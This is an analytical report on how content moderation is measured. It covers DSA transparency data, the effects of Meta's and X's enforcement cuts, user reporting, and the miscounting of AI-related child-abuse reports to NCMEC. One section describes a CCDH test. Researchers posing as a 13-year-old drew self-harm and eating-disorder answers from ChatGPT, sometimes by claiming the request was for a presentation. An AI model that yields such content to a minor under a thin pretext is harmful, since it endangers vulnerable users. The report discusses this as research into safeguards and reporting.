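Platforms' transparency reports and their statements to the DSA Transparency Database describe the same moderation work, so researchers can check one against the other. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) made the first systematic attempt in *The DSA Transparency Database*. They analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, then compared them with the platforms' most recent transparency reports.

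The worst mismatch was at X, formerly Twitter. X submitted about 466,000 statements and marked all of them as involving no automation. But in its own report, which covered 54 days and partly overlapped with the study period, X said it had used automated means for 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions on accounts. According to the database, X also dealt with every violation on the day the content was created, which is hard to believe if it did all the work manually.

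Other platforms had smaller discrepancies. TikTok's automated share of removals was 45% in its report and 95% in the database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic removal in their reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated, perhaps because they read "partially automated" broadly. Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status under the DSA, before any organisation had that status. Snapchat had an internal programme of the same name, so this looks like an honest mix-up. The periods compared also did not match exactly, so the discrepancies are not in themselves evidence of concealment.

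In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) examined whether the figures in Instagram's first four DSA reports added up, matched the database, and made sense over time.

In the first report, the listed categories of violation accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. The total also included "other violations", which may explain the gap, but readers could not learn what 94% of the removals were for. By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to about 148,000 removals.

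Instagram's third report listed 17.99 million terminated accounts, while the database contained 12.56 million. In the fourth period, the database had the higher figure, with 23.72 million compared with 18.46 million in the report. A broader definition in Instagram's reports cannot alone explain these differences, because it should have made the reports' figure higher both times. Ernst & Young, which audited Instagram under the DSA, found that the company had no fully standardised process for reconciling its reports with the database, according to Sekwenz and colleagues.

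Over the four reports, total removals fell by 91%, from 76.3 million to 6.8 million. The first report had no separate category for spam. Spam made up 29.6 million of the 37.0 million removals in the second report and dropped to 5.2 million in the third. The reports do not explain the sharp falls in the total, so readers cannot tell whether abuse declined, enforcement declined, or the counting method changed.

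### After the common template

The common template should have removed many of these problems. To check whether it did, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025 with the first reports in the new format. The table gives the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own terms, as recorded in each source, and the precision and recall the platforms reported for their automated moderation.

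| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 97% | 73% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 96% | 93% |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 98% | 94% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 98% | 87% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 94% | 95% |
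| X | none | 20.87 million | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertising | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 96% | 99.96% |

For Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising division, the counts in the companies' reports are reasonably close to those in the database. For videos that people upload to YouTube, however, Google's report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database. X still submitted statements only about illegal content, so the database contains none of the 20.87 million actions it took under its own terms. It also still marked nearly all its statements as non-automated, two years after the first audit period. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and half of its statements arrived more than a month after the decision.

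The recall figures should be the most valuable part of the new reports, because they concern the violations that a system misses. However, the large gaps between platforms are much more likely to reflect differences in what the companies measured than in how well their systems work. By the reported figures, X's automation catches almost all violations, Facebook's catches 52%, and YouTube's catches about one violating upload in 670. A platform that checks only violations it already knows about will report much higher recall than one that also samples content its system left alone. Facebook's figure may therefore reflect a more demanding test rather than a weaker system. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy with that 52% recall, an extreme case of the problem that Wei and colleagues had described.

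The precision figures have a similar problem, in that it is easy to quote the wrong one. Meta put its worldwide precision in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, while its EU reports for the second half of that year give 96% and 97%. The two sets of figures may be consistent, since the EU ones are for automated systems and the worldwide ones cover most of Meta's enforcement.

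The later study by Trujillo and colleagues cannot determine which record is right or why the two differ. A mismatch may come from an error, a different reading of the rules, or a different way of counting. The study also cannot detect actions that a platform leaves out of both records. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* that both records are self-reported, so comparing them tests whether a platform's records are consistent, not whether they are accurate. Facebook's close match is therefore good evidence that it keeps orderly records, but not that the 172 million actions were justified or covered most of the abuse.

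### What outside reviewers have checked

A few outsiders have seen more of the platforms' data than the public has. Before its work under the DSA, Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021, including prevalence, which is the share of all views that reviewers judged to be violating. The firm concluded that Meta had calculated the figures fairly "in all material respects", and it also vouched for the controls around the calculation. But it expressly gave no assurance about whether Meta had labelled the content correctly, and prevalence depends on those labels.

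Other reviews examined how the platforms measure content moderation. In 2019, a group of academics received confidential details of how Facebook samples and labels content, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Meta's *Getting better at measurement* (2022) reports that they found the metrics reasonable and in line with best practice. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to review YouTube's violative view rate, and Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) quotes him calling the method "thoroughly sensible". Barnett worked from company documents, interviews and summary data, and did not evaluate the details of YouTube's machine-learning classification, according to the full text from Analysis Group.

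These reviews make it unlikely that Meta or YouTube invents its figures or badly miscalculates them. They also support sampling views as a sound way to estimate what users see. So there is fairly good evidence that violating content, as the companies define and label it, makes up a small share of views on both platforms. The evidence on whether that share has risen or fallen over several years is much weaker, because rules, training and methods have all changed.

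An outsider would need a random sample of views, together with the posts, to check the labels. Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers a legal route to platform data, and Tessa and colleagues propose using it to compare moderated posts with the statements in the database. They note that researchers have struggled to find the request forms, faced overly restrictive eligibility criteria, and received slow and vague replies.

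## What happened when Meta and X reduced enforcement

When a company suddenly changes its enforcement, outsiders can measure abuse before and after the change without access to the company's own labels. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they did not arrange the change. In January 2025, Meta relaxed some of its rules and stopped looking for many kinds of violation. X had cut back enforcement after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in 2022. If enforcement had been achieving little, abuse should hardly have changed after these cuts.

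### What Meta changed

Meta announced several changes at once on 7 January 2025, which makes it hard to trace any effect to one of them. In the United States, it replaced fact-checking by outside organisations with Community Notes, which users write. It also immediately loosened its hate-speech policy worldwide. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) quotes leaked guidance that allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation.

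Meta also began searching only for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and mostly relied on users to report the rest. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta dropped its limits on political content in people's feeds and began recommending more of it.

Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* quotes a video in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but said Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts. In other words, Meta accepted lower recall in exchange for fewer wrongful removals.

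### What Meta's own reports showed

Engadget reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and that its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. Some of the drop in enforcement against hateful content must come from Meta's narrower rules, which allowed posts it would previously have removed.

Meta said its enforcement mistakes in the United States had also fallen by about half. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. If 10% of removals are wrong, cutting removals from 100 million to 50 million cuts mistakes from 10 million to 5 million, even though the company's judgement is no better. A 75% reduction is harder to explain this way, because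 removals would also have to fall by three-quarters. Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better decisions.

Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged in early 2025. The exceptions on Facebook were violent content, which rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, and bullying, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March. In its second-quarter report, it attributed a further rise in violent content to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". This is good evidence that weaker enforcement let more violent content through, because Meta knew what it had changed and had reason to prefer another explanation.

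Meta's figures for hateful content are harder to interpret because the rules changed. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 views go to hateful posts, and new rules permit the posts that receive a quarter of those views. Measured prevalence immediately drops to 15 in 100,000. If views of the hateful posts that are still prohibited then rise by a third, the figure returns to 20, and the company can truthfully report that prevalence has not changed.

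### The study of comments to members of Congress

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published the study *Safety Off*. CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments from the six months before Meta's changes and the six months after, all on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers.

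CCDH used two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to pick out comments that probably broke Meta's rules. It reported that violent threats and hate speech had both quadrupled. But the total number of comments also rose between the two periods, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews. The rates in the table are based on those totals.

| | Before | After | Growth in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
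|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8.2 | 13.6 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31.4 | 53.6 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | | |

Bullying grew exactly in line with the number of comments, so a comment was no more likely to be bullying than before. Per comment, threats became about 66% more common and hate speech about 71% more common, which are large increases but much smaller than a quadrupling.

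The raw counts matter to a member of Congress who receives four times as many threats, even if friendly comments have increased too. But some of the extra comments may have come from Meta's decision to recommend more political content, so the counts reflect everything Meta changed. The rates come closer to measuring the effect of weaker enforcement.

CCDH accounted for the change in rules by using models to classify comments from both periods under Meta's current policies, according to *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), a WIRED article. The increase therefore cannot come from insults that Meta had decided to allow. If those insults also became more common, the study understates the change in what politicians had to read.

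The classifier is a weaker point. CCDH checked its output by hand and found it to be about 79% accurate, which probably means that human reviewers agreed with 79% of the flags they checked. If the figure covered all comments, the classifier would have mislabelled some 1.6 million, yet it flagged only about 100,000. If 79% of the flagged threats were genuine in both periods, there were about 1,400 in the first and 6,000 in the second, which is still a fourfold rise. The comparison would be misleading only if the classifier made proportionally more mistakes in the second period, perhaps because angrier commenters used more violent figures of speech.

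### Other explanations for the increase

*Safety Off* argues that the surge in abuse and the collapse in enforcement "track one another almost exactly", but it compares only two periods, so anything else that changed in January 2025 would track the surge just as well. Donald Trump returned to the presidency 13 days after Meta's announcement, and members of Congress were soon voting on a contentious agenda. Threats against members were also already growing. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* quotes CCDH, citing the Capitol Police, as saying that they had reached historic levels in recent years. However, the six months before the change included a presidential election, so that period was not calm either.

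The way CCDH collected its data could also exaggerate the rise. Researchers can collect only the Facebook comments that haven't been deleted. If CCDH collected both sets at about the same time, Facebook, the commenters and the politicians' staff had at least six months longer, on average, to delete comments from the earlier period. That period would then look more civil even if nothing had changed.

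The choice of politicians raises a similar problem. If CCDH ranked members by their follower counts in 2026, the sample favours those who became famous during 2025, and growing fame attracts more comments and threats. A ranking from before January 2025 would avoid this. Either way, the 100 most-followed members are a poor guide to what happened to less prominent members, let alone ordinary users.

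Still, weaker enforcement could account for the whole increase in the rate of threats. By CCDH's count from Meta's reports, Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If Facebook had been removing 57% of threats and then halved that to 28.5%, the share left online would have risen from 43% to 71.5%. That is a 66% increase, even if people wrote no more threats than before. Nobody outside Meta knows the real removal rate for threats, so this shows only that the explanation is possible. The data would look the same if people had written 66% more threats and enforcement had not changed.

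Data from other platforms could help to separate the effect of Meta's decision from a wider rise in violent rhetoric. *Tick tock traitor*, by the extremism think tank ISD, covers a rise in such rhetoric against US officials. ISD used OpenAI's models to classify a random sample of 800,000 posts from about 16 million. If violent rhetoric rose by as much on platforms that had not changed their enforcement, Meta's decision would look much less important. For instance, if threats per comment rose by 66% on Facebook and by 40% elsewhere, the increase specific to Facebook would be about 19%, since 1.66 ÷ 1.40 is roughly 1.19.

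For *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, analysed 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress from 1 January to 7 April 2025. It counted about 6.5 antisemitic comments a day before 4 February and nearly 30 a day afterwards, according to The Jerusalem Post.

But Meta had announced its changes four weeks before 4 February, so most of the ADL's "before" period came after the announcement. Meta may have switched off its detection software later than it changed its rules, which would fit the delay. Also on 4 February, Trump, standing beside Israel's prime minister, proposed that the United States take over Gaza. Either the software change or the proposal could explain a sudden rise in antisemitic comments. The ADL has only six days of data from before the announcement,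 which is not enough to determine the cause.

### How Meta's average and CCDH's counts can both be right

Meta responded to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* reported. It also said it could not address the claims because it had not received the study before publication. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the study, and many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before the study came out. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules, which would mean its systems had missed them for about a year.

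Meta's claim about prevalence and CCDH's result can both be true. Suppose people view content on Facebook 100 billion times, and 20 million of those views, or 0.02%, are of hateful content, including 1 million views of hateful comments on politicians' pages. If that 1 million quadruples and nothing else changes, hateful views rise to 23 million, or 0.023%, which still rounds to 0.02%.

A change that greatly affects 100 politicians is far too small to show up in a worldwide average. CCDH found about 23,000 more hateful comments in the second six months than in the first, while Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in a single quarter of 2025, even after reducing enforcement.

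The two measures also weight threats differently. Prevalence is a share of views, so a threat far down a long thread, which almost nobody opens, barely raises the figure. CCDH counted that threat the same as any other. Meta's measure is better for judging what most users see, but it's a poor measure of danger to the person under attack, because a single determined reader can harm them.

CCDH has its own interest in the result, so its choices are worth checking as carefully as Meta's. It had predicted that abuse would surge, and it used the study to promote a petition, *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, which asks Zuckerberg to restore proactive enforcement. The per-comment rates, which come from CCDH's own data, still show a substantial rise in threats and hate speech.

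### Asking users

Surveys can capture speech that people find hateful but the new rules permit, which both Meta and CCDH leave out. Sherman and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, surveyed 7,032 users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. About 72% said that harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves.

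The three groups recruited respondents through their mailing lists and social media accounts. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) notes that respondents were mostly women and LGBTQ people. Many had probably already heard from the groups that Meta's changes were dangerous. One question mentioned Meta's "recent rollbacks" before asking how concerned they were. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not apply to Meta's users in general. The survey was also run only once, so respondents had to remember what their feeds had been like months earlier.

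The 72% is therefore not an estimate of how many users saw more abuse. The survey is more useful for its accounts of what happened to people. Some respondents, for example, reported explicit threats and learned that Facebook had found no violation. To measure a change, researchers would need to ask a random sample of users the same question several times, starting before the policy changed. The question would need to cover what users had seen in the past few weeks, without mentioning the policy.

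### The evidence from X

After buying Twitter, Musk fired its moderation and fact-checking teams and relied on Community Notes instead, according to Christopher. CCDH later analysed replies on X to 10 candidates in closely fought races and found that violent threats and wishes of harm rose fivefold in the run-up to the November 2026 midterm elections.

This is weak evidence about the effect of Musk's cuts, because both ends of the comparison fall years after them and hostility towards candidates tends to grow as an election approaches. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) tested how X applies its own rules and found the enforcement inconsistent. The result is useful evidence about X in 2026, but without the same test from 2021 it cannot show that enforcement used to be better.

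Even with data from before and after the takeover, the effects of reduced enforcement would be harder to measure on X than on Facebook. A controversial new owner drives some users away and attracts others. If 10 million people who never posted abuse leave, the abusive share of posts will rise even if no remaining user behaves any worse. Researchers can partly correct for this by following the same accounts before and after, but they would then miss abuse from people who joined because the rules had become looser, which is one of the effects they'd want to measure.

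### When Meta made enforcement stricter

Meta had tightened its moderation before the 2020 US election. Christopher reports that, according to research by Magdalena Wojcieszak, a professor of communication, this reduced people's exposure to misinformation by 72%. It did not detectably change their political attitudes or make them less polarised, although many had expected misinformation to cause such harm. CCDH's study concerns threats that people posted, so it cannot show whether violence against politicians became more likely.

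### What outsiders can measure for themselves

When Facebook's removals halved, readers couldn't tell from Meta's totals whether users were posting less abuse or Facebook was leaving more of it up. Despite its weaknesses, CCDH's study answers that question because CCDH could examine the comments that remained. CCDH could also apply the same rules to both periods and focus on abuse of politicians, which is hidden in the worldwide average. Other researchers could repeat the work with different politicians or a better classifier, at least for comments that are still online.

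Outsiders could not study ChatGPT or Claude this way, because they cannot collect other people's conversations. If an AI provider weakened its monitoring, they could send the same forbidden requests before and after the change and compare the answers. That would show whether the model had changed what it refuses, but not how many real users had begun to exploit the change.

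## Reports of abuse: who files them and how they are miscounted

People who can't inspect a service can still complain about it, and platforms count these complaints. The count depends on how much abuse there is, but also on who sees it, whether they bother to report it and how easy the form is to use:

Genuine reports = violations × share seen by someone who objects × share of those they try to report × share of attempts that succeed

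Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break a platform's rules. People who object see half of them and try to report a tenth of what they see. The reporting form works for four attempts out of five, so the platform receives 4,000 reports. If the abusers move to private groups, where people who object see only a tenth of the posts, reports fall to 800 although there is just as much abuse. If the platform instead fixes its form so that every attempt succeeds, reports rise from 4,000 to 5,000.

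Organised false reporting distorts the count further. If 600 opponents of a journalist each report ten of her harmless posts, the platform receives 10,000 reports instead of 4,000, and the share its reviewers uphold falls from 100% to 40%. Someone who reads only the totals might think abuse had more than doubled, although the extra reports all came from a small group using the form to harass one person.

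Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 current and former staff of online services, including WhatsApp and Instagram's messaging service. They rated user reports the most useful way to detect most types of abuse, with child sexual abuse imagery the main exception. But the services' reporting forms did not consistently include all the relevant types, so some abuse would be missing from the counts even if users were willing to report it. The survey went to 58 people, partly through personal contacts, and it measured staff opinions of user reports, not how much abuse the reports uncover.

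### How few reports come from victims

The most detailed public record of who reports abuse covers child sexual exploitation. In the United States, companies and the public report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the public sent 170,193 of the 21.3 million reports that year, or 0.8%. About 5,700 came directly from victims.

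Nobody knows how many victims there are, so these figures do not give the share who report. They do allow a rough check for one crime, financial sextortion, in which an offender obtains a sexual image of someone, usually a teenage boy, and demands money. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of this crime a day, or about 50,000 a year. Even if all 5,700 victim reports had concerned it, victims would have filed only about one in nine. Some victims may have complained to a platform, which then filed a report in its own name.

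NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a free service that lets people anonymously ask platforms to remove explicit images of them from before they turned 18. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, about 23 times the number of victim reports to the CyberTipline. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since some people use Take It Down because they fear an image might spread. Still, the gap suggests that the number of complaints depends a great deal on what people get in return for filing one.

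Reports from trained people are usually right. Child-safety hotlines sent Amazon 676 notifications of possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2025, and Amazon confirmed 595 of them, or 88%. Ordinary users are probably right less often, because they know the rules less well and some of them report posts they merely dislike.

A company's automated detection looks better when users report little. In *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, Brooks (2026) writes that automated systems found 99.57% of the content Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, and presents this as a sign that the technology works well. Like Facebook's proactive rate, the figure does not show how much the systems missed.

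### Who could report misuse of a chatbot

The user is the only witness to most chatbot misuse. Almost nobody who would object sees it, so better reporting forms would hardly increase the number of reports.

People who find fake nude pictures of themselves are an exception, because they know that they have been wronged. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes British under-18s who report sexual images of themselves and say the images are faked or manipulated. (The IWF, or Internet Watch Foundation, is a British nonprofit that investigates reports of child sexual abuse imagery.) But the picture does not show which company's model made it, so the complaint goes to a hotline or a social network rather than the AI provider. Watermarks could help identify the provider. Amazon puts an invisible one in every picture its image models make and offers a tool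 to check for it. This doesn't help with pictures from models that don't add watermarks, and a victim would have to know that the tool exists.

A chatbot's answer can also harm the user who asked for it, for example by giving a teenager advice on extreme dieting. A user who wanted the advice has little reason to report it. A parent who later reads the conversation is more likely to do so.

### CCDH's test of ChatGPT's reporting form

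CCDH, which ran the study of threats on Facebook, also tested what happens when a young user does complain. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot was reluctant, they sometimes said the request was for a presentation. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers individually through OpenAI's web form for EU users. They watched the girl's inbox for two weeks and received one reply, after seven days, which didn't indicate which report it was answering.

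The single reply to these 20 reports can't support an estimate of how often OpenAI responds, because the reports all came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations. OpenAI may have treated them as duplicates and answered them together, or a single fault, such as a spam filter, may have stopped the other replies. In either case, the test is closer to one observation than to 20. If the reports had come from 20 different people, one reply would have meant that OpenAI's true response rate was very probably below 25%.

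The test also measured OpenAI's replies, not what it did with the reports. OpenAI may have read all 20 and passed them to the people who train the model, or it may have ignored them. CCDH could have learned more by repeating the requests weeks later to see whether the answers had changed, although an improvement might have had other causes. Because the researchers chose the worst answers, the test does not show how often ChatGPT gives harmful ones.

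It does show that a user could file 20 reports about suicide and eating disorders from a child's account and learn almost nothing about what happened to them. That is a failing, since people who hear nothing back have less reason to report again. A larger test would use many accounts on different days and include reports of harmless answers, to see whether OpenAI can tell them from harmful ones.

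### How Amazon's reports became an AI crisis

Companies rather than users file nearly all CyberTipline reports, and their counts are no easier to interpret. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation that they know about, but according to Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, it does not require them to look for it or to send consistent details. The counts therefore depend on the reporting rules and on each company's practices. Companies did not have to report child sex trafficking until 2024. They filed 8,480 reports of it in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the new law. Shehan, an NCMEC vice president, considers the new figure more realistic, but the increase does not show that trafficking grew twelvefold.

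NCMEC also counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained no information that investigators could act on.

Amazon had been scanning pictures and videos from the public web for known CSAM before using them to train its models. It used hash-matching software, which can allow for small differences so that it still recognises a picture after someone has cropped or compressed it. Amazon deliberately chose a tolerant setting, which catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

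This was sensible for cleaning training data, because wrongly discarding a harmless picture hardly matters. But Amazon also sent every match to NCMEC as a report of suspected abuse, whereas its photo storage service has people check matches. Amazon scanned billions of files, so even a tiny error rate would have produced a great many false reports. If it scanned two billion, wrongly matching one harmless file in 1,800 would produce more than a million.

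The CyberTipline form then made these reports look like reports of AI-generated content, because it has a single box labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking the box means that a file's content is believed to be AI-generated, but Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies use it more broadly. Some tick it when a user types a request for CSAM or uploads a known abuse picture to an AI tool. Amazon ticked it for old pictures in training data. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text field, but they often don't.

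In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The Star republished the article as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). The Times added a correction a day after publishing the article, saying that the reports also included attempts to create such material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The corrected description was still wrong about most of the reports. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) said the number of reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, without explaining what they contained. A press release for a US Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material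 was proliferating.

A Bloomberg investigation, which The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), corrected this in January 2026. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that its setting produced "a high percentage of false positives". Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.

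Almost all of the matches were false, though early accounts of the correction described the files mainly as real abuse material and said only that many of the matches might be false. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had opened an inquiry into eight companies' reports, Amazon (2026) wrote that its staff had since reviewed the 1,098,047 matches. Only 4,376 were CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6%. Within nine months, the accepted explanation of the reports had changed from new AI-generated pictures to old pictures of real victims, and then to pictures that mostly showed no abuse.

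### What the other AI-related reports contained

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 reports that did not come from Amazon's scans.

| What the report described | Reports, at least |
|---|---|
| Users altering or manipulating a CSAM file with AI tools, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
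| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |

These rows add up to about 330,000, roughly 70,000 fewer than the total without Amazon's reports. The second-largest category is reports that NCMEC could not classify, so the form also failed for companies other than Amazon.

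NCMEC combines three of the categories into a figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. Brooks describes these as reports "involving AI-generated content", but only the 7,000 clearly concern AI-generated pictures that exist. The rest include attempts that may have failed, and uploads where the report does not include what the user asked for. By November 2026, a third total was circulating for the same year. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), the research institute Childlight cited NCMEC data for more than 400,000 AI-linked reports, which is roughly the total without Amazon's reports.

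AI-related reports to NCMEC from everyone except Amazon rose between six and eleven times in a year. The range is wide because it is unclear how many of the 30,759 reports filed by Amazon's AI division in 2024 NCMEC had counted as AI-related. Some of the increase may reflect more scanning by AI companies rather than more abuse. After the Bloomberg investigation, Pfefferkorn wrote that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", relying on an NCMEC official's remark that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes". That is hard to reconcile with the 400,000 reports NCMEC counted two months later.

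Better evidence of a real increase comes from the IWF, whose analysts assess the material themselves instead of relying on a box that a company ticked. They found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* lists 4,586 still images for 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded that year, and the IWF found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These counts depend on where the analysts look and whether they can still recognise AI-made material. But they support the conclusion that AI-generated abuse material was growing very fast from a low base, which is a more modest claim than the headlines made.

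### The AI-generated files that companies did not flag

The same form also hid AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 of the pictures and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. Amazon's million reports don't add to the 11,000 because that figure counts files, and Amazon sent none.

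If NCMEC's labels are right, companies flagged at most about 7% of the AI-generated files they sent. The reporting form had no option for flagging them until October 2023, but that explains little of the gap, since NCMEC received far fewer AI-related reports that year than later. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically trying to work out whether AI made it. This seems to be the main reason for the gap. The true number of AI-generated files may be higher than NCMEC's count, because its staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, while companies sent 21.2 million different pictures and videos.

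The two errors do not cancel out, because they caused different problems. Amazon's reports exaggerated how much AI-generated material the CyberTipline was receiving, and the missing flags left investigators to work out for themselves which pictures might show a real child in danger.

Fixing the second error will produce another misleading jump. In August 2026 Google announced software that tags likely AI-generated files in its reports. In 30 days it tagged about 50,000, more than four times as many as all companies had flagged in three years. If other companies follow, the number of flagged files will rise sharply even if offenders make no more AI-generated files than before. The software will also make mistakes. The 50,000 were about 6% of the files it analysed, so if it wrongly tagged 1% of the files that weren't AI-generated, nearly 8,000 of its tags would be false.

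### What an AI incident form should ask

A form for reporting any kind of AI misuse, such as fraud or malware, would have the same problems if it had one box for AI. The box would cover cases where a user asked for malware and was refused, where a model wrote working malware, and where a company found malware elsewhere and suspected that AI had written it. In the first case a safeguard may have worked, in the second one failed, and the third may have nothing to do with the reporting company's model. The form should have separate questions about what the user tried to do, whether the model helped, and where the material came from.

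The reporting form should also record how the company found the case and whether a person checked it. If Amazon had needed to mark a million reports "automatic match, not reviewed", the headlines would have been harder to justify. The form also needs a "not checked" option for AI's role. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software library for filing CyberTipline reports, still had only a yes-or-no field for AI-generated content in March 2026. A company that leaves the field blank may have found no sign of AI or may never have looked.

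People give up on long forms, so a teenager reporting a chatbot's answer should need only to point to it. The provider already has the conversation and can supply the details. Companies may also leave optional fields empty. In 2025, more than half the reports from each of 12 companies, including the AI companies xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, lacked enough information to tell where the offence took place. Outside pressure seems to have helped. In August 2026, NCMEC credited Grassley's inquiry with prompting "substantive measures" by all eight companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, although NCMEC had already seen better reports from Amazon, Grindr and xAI early that year.

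The organization that runs a reporting form should publish totals with and without the largest reporter, and check a random sample of each large reporter's cases before announcing a trend. A small sample is enough to find out whether a company's reports are mostly wrong, although estimating how common a rare harm is can take hundreds of thousands of labels. If reviewers had examined 100 of Amazon's matches at random, they would have had a 94% chance of finding at most one real case. NCMEC could not have done this with the reports it received, because Amazon had not attached the files.

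## How banned users and networks adapt on social platforms

A ban rarely ends the abuse. After a platform detects abuse and responds, the abuser gives up, changes tactics, opens a new account or moves to another service. Unless the abuser gives up, the cycle of abuse, detection and response starts again.

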